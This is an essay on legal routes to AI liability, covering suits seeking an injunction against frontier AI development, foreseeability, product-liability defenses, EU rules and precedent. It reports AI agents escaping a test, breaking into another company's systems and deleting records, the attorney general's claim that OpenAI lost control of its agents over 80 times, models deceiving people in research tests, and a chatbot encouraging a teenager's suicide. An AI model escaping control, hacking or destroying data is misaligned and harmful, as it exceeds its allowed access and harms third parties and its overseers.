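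The nonprofits must next identify an unlawful or unfair practice. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates some other law. Their strongest claim concerns AI agents that break into other people's systems, because hacking is a crime in California. But the criminal statute applies to someone who acts knowingly, and the companies will say that they neither ordered nor expected the break-ins. No statute forbids a company to develop superintelligence. To challenge that, the nonprofits would have to argue either that it is a public nuisance, which requires a judge to weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the activity, or that it is "unfair". California's courts of appeal have never settled on one test of unfairness for suits like this. Some weigh the harm to the public against the company's reasons, and others require a link to a policy that the legislature has already adopted.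 The first test would let a judge consider catastrophic risk directly, while the second would require the nonprofits to find a statute whose policy the companies are defying.

Public officials have an easier time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same law four days after the nonprofits did (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta does not have to show lost money or property, and he can ask for civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot. His case is also narrower. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accepts that AI has "great potential",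 provided that companies develop it safely. A judge could rule for him without deciding whether AI might end the world, because the attack he describes has already happened and he wants to prevent something similar from happening again.

### Could a judge supervise a freeze?

An injunction has to make clear what the company may not do. An order to "stop developing frontier AI" would leave unclear whether engineers may fix a security flaw in an existing model, train a small model for medical images, or run safety experiments. A judge could instead borrow the threshold in California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and forbid any training run above it. Runs that large need data centers full of specialized chips and are hard to hide from an inspector with access to the company's records. But developers also improve models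 after the main training run, using much less computing power, so the order would not stop all development.

Other plaintiffs have asked for conditions instead of a complete halt. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This condition is easier to defend than a freeze but much harder to enforce, because researchers have no accepted test for alignment. A judge would have to choose between disagreeing experts for every new model. Florida's request falls between a freeze and the eight states' condition. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida's attorney general asked a state court on September 28 for a temporary order against new OpenAI models without independent safety guardrails. A judge who specified in the order who the independent experts were and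 what they had to approve could leave most of the technical work to them. As Chayes described, federal judges supervised schools and prisons for years in the 1970s, but they were enforcing constitutional rights, and the institutions changed slowly.

Florida's lawyers made the unusual argument that the defendants want the order. Altman had called for a slowdown, and the lawyers wrote in their motion that the companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can sincerely want a rule for the whole industry and still oppose an order that binds only itself while its rivals catch up. OpenAI's spokesperson said that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit partly addresses this objection by naming five American developers, though a California judge cannot halt work at a laboratory in China. The companies also risk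 antitrust liability if they coordinate a slowdown themselves. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit in which AI users accuse four of them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. A court order imposed after a contested case would be much harder to attack as a conspiracy.

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and the reports do not establish that the motion caused the pause.

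Judges may also conclude that a freeze is not their decision to make, as some have done in climate suits. California has a doctrine that lets judges decline cases on this ground. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents sued over understaffing under the Unfair Competition Law, and an appeals court agreed that the trial judge could decline the case because a state agency was responsible for checking nursing home staffing. Later decisions have limited the doctrine to disputes that someone else can resolve. That helps the nonprofits, since no California agency is responsible for approving training runs.

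The 2025 statute is a harder problem for the nonprofits. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not ban any model. The companies can argue that the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose transparency. The nonprofits can reply that, under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), conduct the legislature has not prohibited can still be unfair unless the legislature has actually permitted it. They are probably right about the rule. But a trial judge has wide discretion over injunctions, and it would be surprising if one shut down the research of five of the world's largest technology developers while a new Congress was preparing to take up AI regulation. An order about how the companies contain and monitor their agents is much more plausible.

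### The collider and the frost-proof potatoes

Two earlier groups each sued to stop a scientific project because of the harm it might cause. One lost and the other won a delay, but neither court decided how dangerous the project was.

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or another exotic object, that would consume the Earth. The collider belonged to CERN, a European organization, but the US government had contributed $531 million. Sancho and Wagner therefore relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. In September 2008 the judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, ruling that the collider was not a major federal action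 because the US contribution was less than a tenth of the cost and gave the United States no control over the project. CERN had sent the first beams around the ring earlier that month.

In 2010 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged only that the experiments might have adverse consequences, and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. The American government also had not caused the danger by failing to write an environmental report, and writing one could not have removed the danger. The same year, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to intervene at CERN. It held that a complainant must explain how the disaster she fears could happen, even if that disaster is the destruction of the Earth.

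A court could stop the release of the engineered bacteria because a federal agency regulated the experiment. Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and they planned to spray it on a plot of potatoes. The National Institutes of Health, which oversaw genetic experiments by the researchers it funded, approved the plan in 1983. An activist group led by Jeremy Rifkin sued under NEPA. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction against the experiment because the agency had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The court did not find that they would spread or do any damage. The scientists could go ahead once the agency had properly considered that risk, and they sprayed the potatoes in April 1987.

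The appeals court also threw out the broader part of the trial judge's order, which had barred the agency from approving any other outdoor release of engineered organisms. Similarly, in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that farmers had standing to sue over a substantial risk that engineered alfalfa would cross-pollinate with their crops, but it overturned a nationwide ban on planting as broader than the evidence justified. Both decisions would make it harder to win an order halting a whole industry.

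*Heckler* would be hard to repeat for AI. Training a model doesn't require a federal agency's approval, so there is no official decision for a court to find inadequate. The Supreme Court also told judges in 2025 to defer heavily to agencies in NEPA cases. The AI plaintiffs do have one advantage over Sancho and Wagner. The companies they want to stop have offices in California, and an order against those companies would stop the activity, whereas CERN was beyond the Hawaii court's practical reach.

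### Weighing a tiny chance of losing everything

No court reached the merits of the collider case, but in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson worked out how a court might have decided it. He found that the usual balancing of hardships fails. If the possible harm is the destruction of the planet, any probability above zero seems to outweigh any hardship from stopping, so a plaintiff with a wild enough theory would always win.

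Putting numbers on the risk does not solve the problem, because the decision depends on probabilities that no witness can measure. Suppose a black hole would kill 8 billion people. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is 8 lives, and a judge might let a multibillion-dollar experiment proceed. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000, and she probably would not. She would also struggle to find neutral witnesses, since the people who understood the collider best were mostly particle physicists, whose field depended on it.

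The experts' low estimate may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose that CERN's experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster would be one in ten thousand if their argument contained one. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in ten million (0.001 × 0.0001), a hundred times the experts' figure. The physicists' argument for safety had already changed. They first thought that colliders were far too weak to make black holes. After theorists suggested in 2001 that the new machine might make some, CERN's safety reviewers relied on a prediction that tiny black holes evaporate. By 2008, they had added the argument that very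 dense stars survive natural bombardment by similar particles.

Johnson therefore suggests that a judge who cannot check the physics should examine how the experts reached their conclusion. She can ask how firm the underlying theory is, whether the scientific work was careful, and whether the people vouching for the experiment overlooked warnings or had careers or money at stake. Judges routinely consider such questions when deciding whether to believe an accountant or a surgeon.

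His approach suits frontier AI better than it suits the collider. Nearly all the physicists thought the collider's danger was negligible, while the heads of several AI companies describe the danger from their technology as substantial, so a court would mostly avoid the problem of weighing a tiny probability. The theory behind AI is also much weaker than the physics behind the collider, because nobody can yet predict from first principles what a new model will do. AI companies also have an enormous financial interest in going ahead. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped from a test, and learned of their attack on another company only when that company reported it days later. If he proves this, a judge would have good reason to distrust OpenAI's assurances about its next test, and could require an outside monitor for that test without estimating the probability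 of extinction.

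## How do courts treat dangers that nobody had identified?

An outside monitor can watch only for dangers that somebody has thought of. When a new kind of accident happens, a court has to decide whether a company should pay for harm that it did not expect and perhaps could not have expected. By then the danger is obvious, but judges and jurors must try to put that aside and ask what the company knew, or should have known, when it acted.

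### What has to be foreseeable

Foreseeability can decide a negligence case at several stages. In many states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The jury considers it when deciding breach, because a careful company takes precautions only against risks it can anticipate. In Learned Hand's formula, P is the probability of harm as it looked before the accident. Even a careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless, a limit that lawyers call scope of liability or proximate cause.

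The classic case on scope is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian appeal that the Privy Council decided in London. Engineers on a ship of that name had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, hot metal ignited floating cotton waste, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for the fire.

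If the wharf's owners had proved that anyone could foresee a fire, they would also have proved that their own welders were careless, which at that time would have defeated their claim. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire did not have this problem. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966) they brought different evidence, and the Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognized a small risk of fire. It held the operators liable because a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage when avoiding it costs nothing. The two cases therefore reached opposite findings on whether the same fire was foreseeable. The outcome of a dispute over an AI accident could likewise depend on which plaintiff sues first and what she can find out about what the developer knew.

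A plaintiff has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the details. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in and was burned by an explosion that nobody could have predicted. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. But in *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), someone knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals, where it reacted with the heat and caused an eruption that burned a worker. He lost because the judges treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash, which was foreseeable. They could easily have described both as burns from hot liquid. Courts have a lot of freedom in how they describe the harm, and their choice often decides the case.

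Whether the size of the harm was foreseeable matters less. A defendant who should have foreseen a small fire generally pays for a large one, and American courts apply the same principle. So a developer that could foresee its agent damaging one company's computers would have trouble escaping liability just because the agent damaged computers at ten thousand companies.

### Do published warnings make AI harms foreseeable?

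For familiar harms, foreseeability is rarely a serious obstacle, since incidents like those at Replit and PocketOS have already put developers on notice.

Developers have written much of the evidence that plaintiffs could use in cases over predicted harms. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. If a terrorist used that model to make a pathogen, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen this kind of misuse. It is also becoming hard to call loss of control unforeseeable. Researchers have published tests in which models deceive people, and California and New York now require frontier developers to plan for a model that carries out a cyberattack without human supervision.

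A developer might argue that only the terrorist is responsible. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but are less likely to when the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Robert Stevens, a Florida photo editor, died in the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, and his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that a laboratory with such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that failed to secure the weights of a dangerous model.

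A developer's warning about a danger does not by itself prove negligence. Car makers foresee thousands of deaths every year, and they are not negligent for selling cars. The plaintiff must also show that a careful developer would have acted differently, and an engineer cannot work out what to fix from a chief executive's remark that AI could end civilization. A safety report describing the same failure in the same model is much better evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats foreseeability as one of several things a court should examine when an agent causes harm, including who controlled the agent and how far it strayed from its assigned task. An agent that deletes files while tidying them has stayed close to its task. If it broke into a competitor's network instead, the developer could more plausibly say that nobody expected that particular act, but it could not deny that agents were expected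 to stray sometimes.

Gabriel Weil thinks that negligence law fails when harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because the plaintiff cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that he has found no AI developer arguing in court that it could neither predict nor control its model. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. The other defense would have invited punitive damages. Ramakrishnan is probably right about harms that somebody has described. A developer that knows its models misbehave in unpredictable ways can foresee misbehavior, even if it cannot foresee what kind.

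His reply is weaker for unimagined harms, where no earlier incident or warning exists. If a model kills people by a method that nobody had thought of, a court could follow *Hughes* and ignore the method, because death from an uncontrolled model is a foreseeable kind of harm, or it could follow *Doughty* and treat the method as a new danger. A new kind of injury may also fall outside what negligence law protects. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, so that the company has to pay for an investigation. A person who did this might be committing a federal crime, but tort law would give the company nothing. He wants courts to fill such gaps by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes if a person did them.

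### Dangers that no scientist could have discovered

The problem arises even under strict liability, where the defendant's care is irrelevant. If a product is said to be defective because it lacked a warning, the court still has to decide whether a manufacturer can be liable for not mentioning a danger that science had not discovered. The argument that it cannot is called the state-of-the-art defense. New Jersey's highest court rejected this defense and then largely restored it two years later.

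In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court heard claims from workers who had fallen ill after handling asbestos, which some had begun doing in the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors thought asbestos insulation was safe and that only workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed far more dust, were in danger. The workers disputed this, but the court assumed it was true. It unanimously held that the manufacturers' argument was no defense, because the products were unsafe without a warning regardless of what anyone knew at the time.

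The court thought this rule would work better in practice. Manufacturers can insure against undiscovered defects and include the premium in their prices, so that all their customers share a cost that would otherwise fall on the sick. Scientific knowledge also depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for undiscovered hazards gives them a reason to look for them. Under the alternative rule, jurors would have to decide what scientists could have discovered in some past year, and what they would have discovered if the industry had spent enough on research. The court doubted that jurors could even understand those questions.

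In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court heard the case of Carol Ann Feldman, whose teeth were gray because her father, a doctor, had given her an antibiotic called Declomycin when she was a small child. The manufacturer said it had not known about this side effect when it sold the drug. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about, since a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing." It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it, and three justices joined both decisions.

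Manufacturers still face a demanding test under *Feldman*. A company must know what an expert in its field would know, keep up with new research, and take account of complaints from doctors and customers. A company that claims a danger was unknowable must prove it. Declomycin's maker could not prove this for the whole period. In November 1962 it had proposed a warning about discolored teeth for all its drugs of this type, but it sold Declomycin without one until December 1963. The court ordered a new trial even though the company had some excuse, since the Food and Drug Administration had written that there was almost no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular.

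Other courts have mostly preferred this approach to *Beshada*. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to defend themselves by showing that nobody could have known of the danger. Without that defense, it said, a manufacturer would become "the virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. New Jersey's model jury instruction on design defects still requires a defendant who claims a danger was unknowable to prove it.

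*Beshada*'s argument about research is stronger for frontier AI than it was for asbestos. Any hospital could study sick insulation workers, but only a few companies can study an unreleased model, so what is known about that model depends largely on what its developer chooses to find out. *Feldman* partly addresses this problem by treating the developer as if it knew whatever it could reasonably have learned. A developer that skipped a standard test could not use its ignorance of the result as a defense. The two rules differ only for dangers that reasonable research would have missed. Victims of those dangers would be compensated under *Beshada*, but the rule would do little to prevent the harm, because the developer would not know which research to fund.

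Neither decision covers a model that the company has not released to anyone. Ramakrishnan points out that products liability applies only to products a company sells or distributes. If a model escapes during internal testing, or a thief steals its weights, the victims have to rely on negligence. Some of the least understood dangers may arise this way, since developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

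### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took care, but they have a development-risk defense, which resembles the American state-of-the-art defense. A manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. A developer that continues to update a model on its own servers still controls it, so it must also keep up with discoveries made after release. Member states may remove the defense for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

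The test is objective. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that manufacturers are judged by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what is usual in the industry, provided that they could have had access to that knowledge. The court's adviser gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find.

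It is unclear how this test applies to an AI model. A developer could have discovered almost any dangerous behavior by typing in the victim's words and seeing the same kind of answer, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. If European courts say that a defect is discoverable whenever some test would have revealed it, the defense will almost never help a developer. If they ask what a thorough search with known methods would have found, the result will be close to *Feldman*.

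The directive also helps plaintiffs get evidence, which matters more in Europe than in the United States because most European countries have nothing like American discovery. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, the court presumes either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may try to rebut each presumption.

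These rules would not help Harlan Freight, because only individuals can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for business, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the rules apply only to products put on the market after that date. The 1985 rules continue to apply to a model already on sale by then, unless the developer later modifies it substantially.

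The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims, including those by businesses like Harlan, therefore remain under each country's own law.

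### Proving what went wrong in an opaque model

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and even its developer usually cannot trace why it produced a particular answer. Several scholars think this will defeat plaintiffs in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about breach is overblown. In a case about a car's design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell, and the car's accident record. In a case about a careless employee, they look at hiring and training, and nobody has to explain how the employee's brain works. A jury can judge an AI developer's testing and release decisions in the same way.

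Causation is harder to prove, because a plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused her injury. Suppose a chatbot gives a man dangerous medical advice, and he proves that the developer should have run one more safety test. He must still show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. If the test would have caught only 40 percent of such failures, he cannot show that it would probably have prevented his injury. If courts applied this rule strictly, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for skipping a test that could have prevented 40 percent of the injuries.

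Weil sees this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole group of deserving plaintiffs. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a Navy hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

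This reasoning helps the man who received bad medical advice, since safety tests look for dangerous advice. It helps much less when nobody had imagined the harm. If nobody knew that this type of accident could occur, the victim cannot argue that the developer was careless because it increased the risk of one. The old requirement of foreseeability therefore still matters, because carelessness is hard to prove without it.

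### When bad behavior is evidence enough

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a clear malfunction would be enough to get a case to the jury. The plaintiff would not have to hire an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. The idea builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under that rule, if a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

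In the mild version of his proposal, the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to. In a stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it took reasonable care. He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates a clear expectation of safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot would qualify if it encouraged a teenager to kill himself or confirmed a psychotic man's belief that his mother was plotting to murder him.

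The definition based on the developer's intentions is the most doubtful because it could penalize a company for setting itself high standards. Each failure of a safeguard would count as a malfunction, so a company with no safeguards would avoid this kind of malfunction entirely. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, calls a similar problem the "perfection tax". As The ALI Adviser summarizes his view, a safeguard malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect, and harm caused by AI does not by itself prove a malfunction.

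If plaintiffs no longer have to prove carelessness in detail, they may uncover less of the information that makes lawsuits useful to regulators and customers. Ramakrishnan takes this objection seriously but thinks it is wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct brings larger awards. Raine's family, for instance, alleged that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market despite objections from safety staff.

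The doctrine would help most when a model has clearly malfunctioned but nobody outside the company can say why. Ramakrishnan justifies it by arguing that an egregious malfunction usually means either that the developer missed something a proper test would have caught, or that it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But when a type of failure is completely new, it may also be that no reasonable test would have caught it. The plaintiff would still reach the jury, but the developer would have a good defense.

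### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan worries that developers will avoid tests for fear of lawsuits. The same fear could discourage them from writing down and publishing what they find. If courts treat a published safety report as proof that a harm was foreseeable, a developer's lawyers may advise it to publish less.

Fear of lawsuits has nevertheless not stopped developers from publishing a great deal, including OpenAI's reports on biological weapons. They may publish because they care about safety, want to influence regulation, or hope to show a jury that they were careful. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much they have chosen not to investigate.

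Courts can reduce companies' incentive to stay ignorant by following *Feldman* and holding them to what they should have known. But this works best where others have done the research. The jury in Feldman's case could read articles about tetracycline and teeth going back to 1956. If only a test on a company's unreleased model could have revealed a danger, and the company never ran that test, a plaintiff may be unable to show what the result would have been.

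Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem either. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that its model caused the harm would hurt the company's defense even more than it does now, because the plaintiff would have to prove little besides causation.

Another option is to keep some evidence out of court. American rules prevent a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. The rule does not cover tests done before an accident. Extending it to those tests would make testing less legally risky for developers, but it would deprive plaintiffs of some of their best evidence.

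Ramakrishnan instead suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate risks. These damages could also apply to a developer that did not disclose an incident, or that never hired competent independent investigators to check for that type of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He also suggests penalizing a developer for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable company used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. This proposal would give each developer a reason to follow its rivals' safety work closely, though it might also make a company hesitate to try a precaution that it could later want to drop.

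He doubts that any of this would be enough. Most of the penalties apply only after someone has won a lawsuit, so a developer that avoids creating evidence may also escape the penalty for doing so. The proposals for independent investigators are less vulnerable to this problem, since a plaintiff can easily find out whether a company hired any, but she must still prove that the company wrongfully caused her injury. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and that the law should require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone is hurt.

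## How far does the ruling in one case reach?

Suppose Harlan Freight wins at trial and the developer owes it $750,000 for the deleted records. The judgment binds those two companies. Harlan cannot sue again over the same deletion, even if it later discovers more losses, and the developer cannot contest fault again once its appeals run out.

A second company that lost records still has to sue for itself, but Harlan's win may make that easier. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court let new plaintiffs rely on an earlier finding against a defendant that had contested the issue, if the trial judge thinks this is fair. Many state courts have a similar rule. If Harlan's jury found that the developer had trained its agent carelessly, the second company might not have to prove that itself. If the developer had won, the second company could still sue, because it had not yet had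 a chance to argue its own case. A developer with thousands of similar customers therefore has a strong reason to settle any case it expects to lose.

A precedent affects people outside the case, but creating one usually takes an appeal. Juries give no reasons, settlements bind only the people who sign them, and a trial judge's written opinion may persuade other judges but does not bind them. When an appeals court decides a question of law, such as whether deleted records count as property, the trial courts below it must follow the answer. Each state's highest court has final authority over that state's tort law, even when a federal judge is hearing the case.

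A ruling can also depend on what one set of plaintiffs proved. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether AI companies may train models on books without permission, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use, a defense to copyright claims, and Vince Chhabria then ruled for Meta. Chhabria thought that AI-written books might flood the market and hurt human authors, but he ruled against the thirteen authors in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) because they had not produced evidence of this, and "courts can't decide cases based on general understandings." In a passage that the Authors Guild quotes, he added that his ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had built a poor record, not that Meta's training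 was lawful, so another author could sue Meta over the same model and win.

### Making a general rule from one case

Lawyers have traditionally seen this attention to the facts as a strength. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards." Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), questioned whether this is a good way to make rules. A rule covers many future disputes, so whoever writes it needs an idea of what those disputes will look like, but a judge has only one of them in front of her. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. Someone buying insurance the week after a hurricane, for instance, will overestimate the chance of another. Schauer thinks judges make the same mistake when they assume the case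 they are hearing is typical.

The cases that reach appeals courts are also unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, imagine a tobacco company that settles most of its suits and appeals the one in which the smoker had ignored especially obvious warnings. An AI developer could similarly settle with a hospital whose agent found a password by itself, and appeal against Harlan, which had handed over its password. The court might then rule that customers bear the loss when an agent misuses access to their systems. That rule could be fair to Harlan but quite wrong for the hospital.

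Schauer and Zeckhauser's main historical example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Alabama won $500,000 from the newspaper over small errors in an advertisement by civil rights leaders, although it was doubtful that his reputation had suffered. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win a libel case only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that the Court would have gone so far if its first case had been a typical one, such as a false report that a local official had stolen money.

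The two writers think legislatures can also be swayed by a single case. Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register, is one of many statutes named after a single victim. But a legislature can at least hold hearings and order a study before it acts, while an appeals court has no investigators and learns mostly what the parties choose to tell it. Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), finds Schauer persuasive about the risks but thinks he may be too severe on the common law as a whole. One reason to agree with her is that later judges can narrow a bad rule when they see a case it does not fit. That requires a steady supply of cases, which most kinds of AI harm have not yet produced.

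Solow-Niederman applies Schauer's argument to generative AI, which produces text and images. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, its complaint put a photograph of two soccer players next to an AI-generated version in which a leg bends unnaturally and the players' arms merge. The ugliness of the copy has little to do with whether copying was legal, but it could influence a judge. In another case, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence for using its summaries of legal points to train a search engine. Solow-Niederman worried that a broad ruling about this specific kind of text could govern chatbots trained on much of the internet. She recommends that the first court to face a new technology rule narrowly. The trial judge in the Ross case did so in February 2025, ruling against Ross and noting that its system was not generative AI.

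She also objects to the narrow range of plaintiffs and courts. Eleven of the fourteen private suits over generative AI that she found pending in October 2023 were in the federal court for Northern California, and many of the plaintiffs were successful authors, artists or large companies. Local attitudes may matter if a jury decides the case. The journalist Kashmir Hill found that audiences in San Francisco and New York reacted very differently to the idea of glasses that recognize faces. Solow-Niederman proposes more litigation by more varied plaintiffs in more places, so that no single unusual case dominates.

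### What a lawsuit does besides deciding the dispute

Solow-Niederman also argues that lawsuits put a subject on the public agenda, even when the plaintiff loses. Karla Ortiz, an artist who sued Stability AI, testified about AI and copyright before a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and thousands of authors signed an open letter while other authors were suing. A complaint also makes a vague worry specific enough to debate. In *A.T. v. OpenAI*, for example, a project manager described the political opinions and technical advice he had posted online, so that a court could consider what he had lost if OpenAI had trained on them. It is hard to say how much of the debate would have happened without the lawsuits, since artists and authors were already angry and well organized.

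Her third benefit is information. Earlier cases, like the one against DuPont, support it better than her own example, *Walters v. OpenAI*. When Walters sued for libel, OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. To show that the case belonged there, the judge ordered OpenAI to name every member of one of its companies, which would have revealed something about its ownership. OpenAI avoided naming them by going back to state court.

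### Harms that nobody sues over

All of this depends on someone bringing a case, and some victims never learn that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password. She knows her money is gone but has no reason to suspect an AI developer.

Other losses are too small for each victim to pursue. If a faulty AI billing system overcharges five million people by $20 each, the total is $100 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20.

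Some harms do not fall on anyone in particular. If AI-generated lies sway an election, a candidate might sue for libel over a lie about her, but voters have no ordinary tort claim for having voted on false information. Nor does anyone have such a claim if people gradually stop believing genuine photographs. Privacy is an intermediate case, because each person loses something but courts often want proof of a more concrete injury. Solow-Niederman reports that programmers who sued GitHub over its AI coding tool lost their privacy claims early in the case because they had not identified specific private information that the tool had misused.

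Catastrophic harm would leave many potential plaintiffs, at least if people survived it. But the smaller incidents that might warn of a catastrophe often fall into these gaps. In Ramakrishnan's example, a model kept entering a company's database without damaging anything. That might never lead to a lawsuit, however much a court could learn from it about the next incident.

### Fifty sets of rules for one model

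The outcome of a lawsuit may depend on the state. Van der Merwe and his co-authors expect states to disagree about whether a developer is liable when a criminal misuses its model, as they have disagreed about gun makers. Ohio's highest court let Cincinnati sue gun makers in 2002 over how they marketed and distributed handguns. Illinois's highest court rejected a similar suit by Chicago two years later. In 2005, Congress overrode much of the disagreement by shielding the gun industry from most suits over the criminal use of its products.

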